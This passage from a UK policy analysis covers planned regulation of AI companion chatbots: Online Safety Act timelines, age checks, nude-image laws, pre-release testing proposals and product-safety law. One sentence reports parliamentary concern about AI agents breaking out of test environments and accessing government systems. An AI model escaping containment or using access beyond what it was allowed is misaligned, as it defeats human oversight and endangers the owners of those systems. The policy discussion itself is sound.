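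| No date | Ofcom sets out how to prove a user is over 16 | Promised in June for "the coming months" | Small |
| No date | Parliament passes a law on nude images and children's devices | Announced on 8 September | Could block nude images |

The progress report is the only item directly about chatbots that has a legal deadline. It would satisfy the law even if it contained no date for the regulations.

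The chatbot restrictions are less certain. DSIT planned further regulations within a year of its July response. Lisa Nandy, who now has the powers, could keep to that timetable, but she could also change the restrictions before laying the regulations.

The wording will also take time. Tech Policy Press says nobody has yet defined "intimate functionality", and expects Britain to be among the first countries to try. It also cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's criticism that the government's plan targets content when the problem is design. Ministers could answer part of that criticism with a broader definition, but a general duty to design chatbots safely would go beyond limiting children's access.

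### Changes that need a new Act

One of the two powers from April deals with illegal content and crime, and the other restricts children's access to services and features. Neither lets ministers require a companion to avoid encouraging emotional dependence in adults. A duty to reduce lawful harm to users of any age would therefore need a new Act, which the government has not proposed.

The government has proposed legislation on nude images. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records Nandy telling MPs on 8 September that this would be "an active Government" on children's safety online. If the law requires phones to detect and block nudity on a child's screen, it could stop an AI companion from showing a child a nude picture, even if the companion's provider is abroad and ignores Ofcom. The duty would fall on the company behind the device, which is easier to find than hundreds of small app developers.

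The effect on AI companions would depend on how the measures are drafted. Protection built only into a phone's camera and photo library would miss images that a chatbot generates inside its own app. Nandy also promised to make the apps children use stop them seeing or sharing nudity, which would cover those images if the definition of an app includes companions. Neither measure would affect erotic text, which many companions can produce.

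### Testing before release

Some MPs and peers want companies to show that AI systems are safe before the public can use them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards for AI, including safety evidence before release, independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a system.

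The committee focuses mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general models. It is worried about incidents such as AI agents breaking out of test environments and accessing government systems. A test designed to prevent such incidents might reveal very little about an AI companion. A companion's provider adds a character, a memory and a reason to keep talking, so it would have to test the finished product over a long conversation.

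Companies might also dispute who should do the testing. In its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, objected that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The developer of a companion's underlying model may be best able to stop it from giving suicide instructions, but the companion's provider decides whether the character acts hurt when a child says goodnight.

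The chatbot offences that Parliament dropped in April would have given providers a strong incentive to test, because a written risk assessment was part of the defence.

The Online Safety Act already requires risk assessments, which are a weaker version of this idea. A new service has three months to complete its first children's assessment, so an app could attract thousands of teenagers before its provider had finished one. A company can also describe a risk in its assessment without testing for it in a single long conversation.

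Ministers could extend part of this duty without a new Act. Under their power over illegal AI-generated content, they could require a provider to assess whether a major update would make its chatbot more likely to help with a crime. They could not use that power to require tests for loneliness or dependence, because those involve lawful conversations.

Product safety law requires manufacturers of many goods to check them before sale, so it might be a better model, but it mainly concerns physical goods. Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025) explains that the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 defines a product as a tangible item, although product regulations may include requirements for intangible components such as software.

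A talking doll could therefore have to meet safety requirements that cover its chatbot. If the company sold the same character as a phone app, the rules would not cover it, because there would be no doll. A chatbot preinstalled on a phone is harder to classify, because it could count as a component of the phone. Parliament could remove the distinction by changing the definition, but product regulators would then need expertise in conversation and child development as well as in batteries and small parts.

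### What companion providers should expect

Providers of text-only one-to-one companions will probably have no new duties under the Online Safety Act before the second half of 2027. If ministers lay the chatbot restrictions before Parliament in July 2027, with about the same lead time as they plan for social media, the rules would take effect towards the end of that year. Providers that offer erotic role-play have the most reason to prepare, because they may need to check users' ages for the first time. They can already choose from the methods Ofcom accepts for proving that a user is over 18.

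Illegal content duties could take longer. Companies did not have to act on illegal content until nearly 17 months after the Online Safety Act became law, largely because Ofcom had to write the codes. A similar delay after regulations in July 2027 would last until December 2028. Ofcom could be quicker this time if it adapts its existing codes, though much of the guidance in them concerns posts and uploads.

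Platforms that host user-made characters should expect changes sooner. Ofcom's revised register may require them to update their risk assessments early in 2027, and the amended codes may follow within weeks. If Talkie does badly in Ofcom's tests, Ofcom could question similar platforms about their own characters. It would be sensible for them to keep records of how they test long conversations with accounts registered to children, since Ofcom can already demand information from them.

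The main change for general assistants would be age checks on features that allow sexually explicit conversation. Their providers may also have to give children regular breaks, but cannot design these until the government decides their length and frequency.
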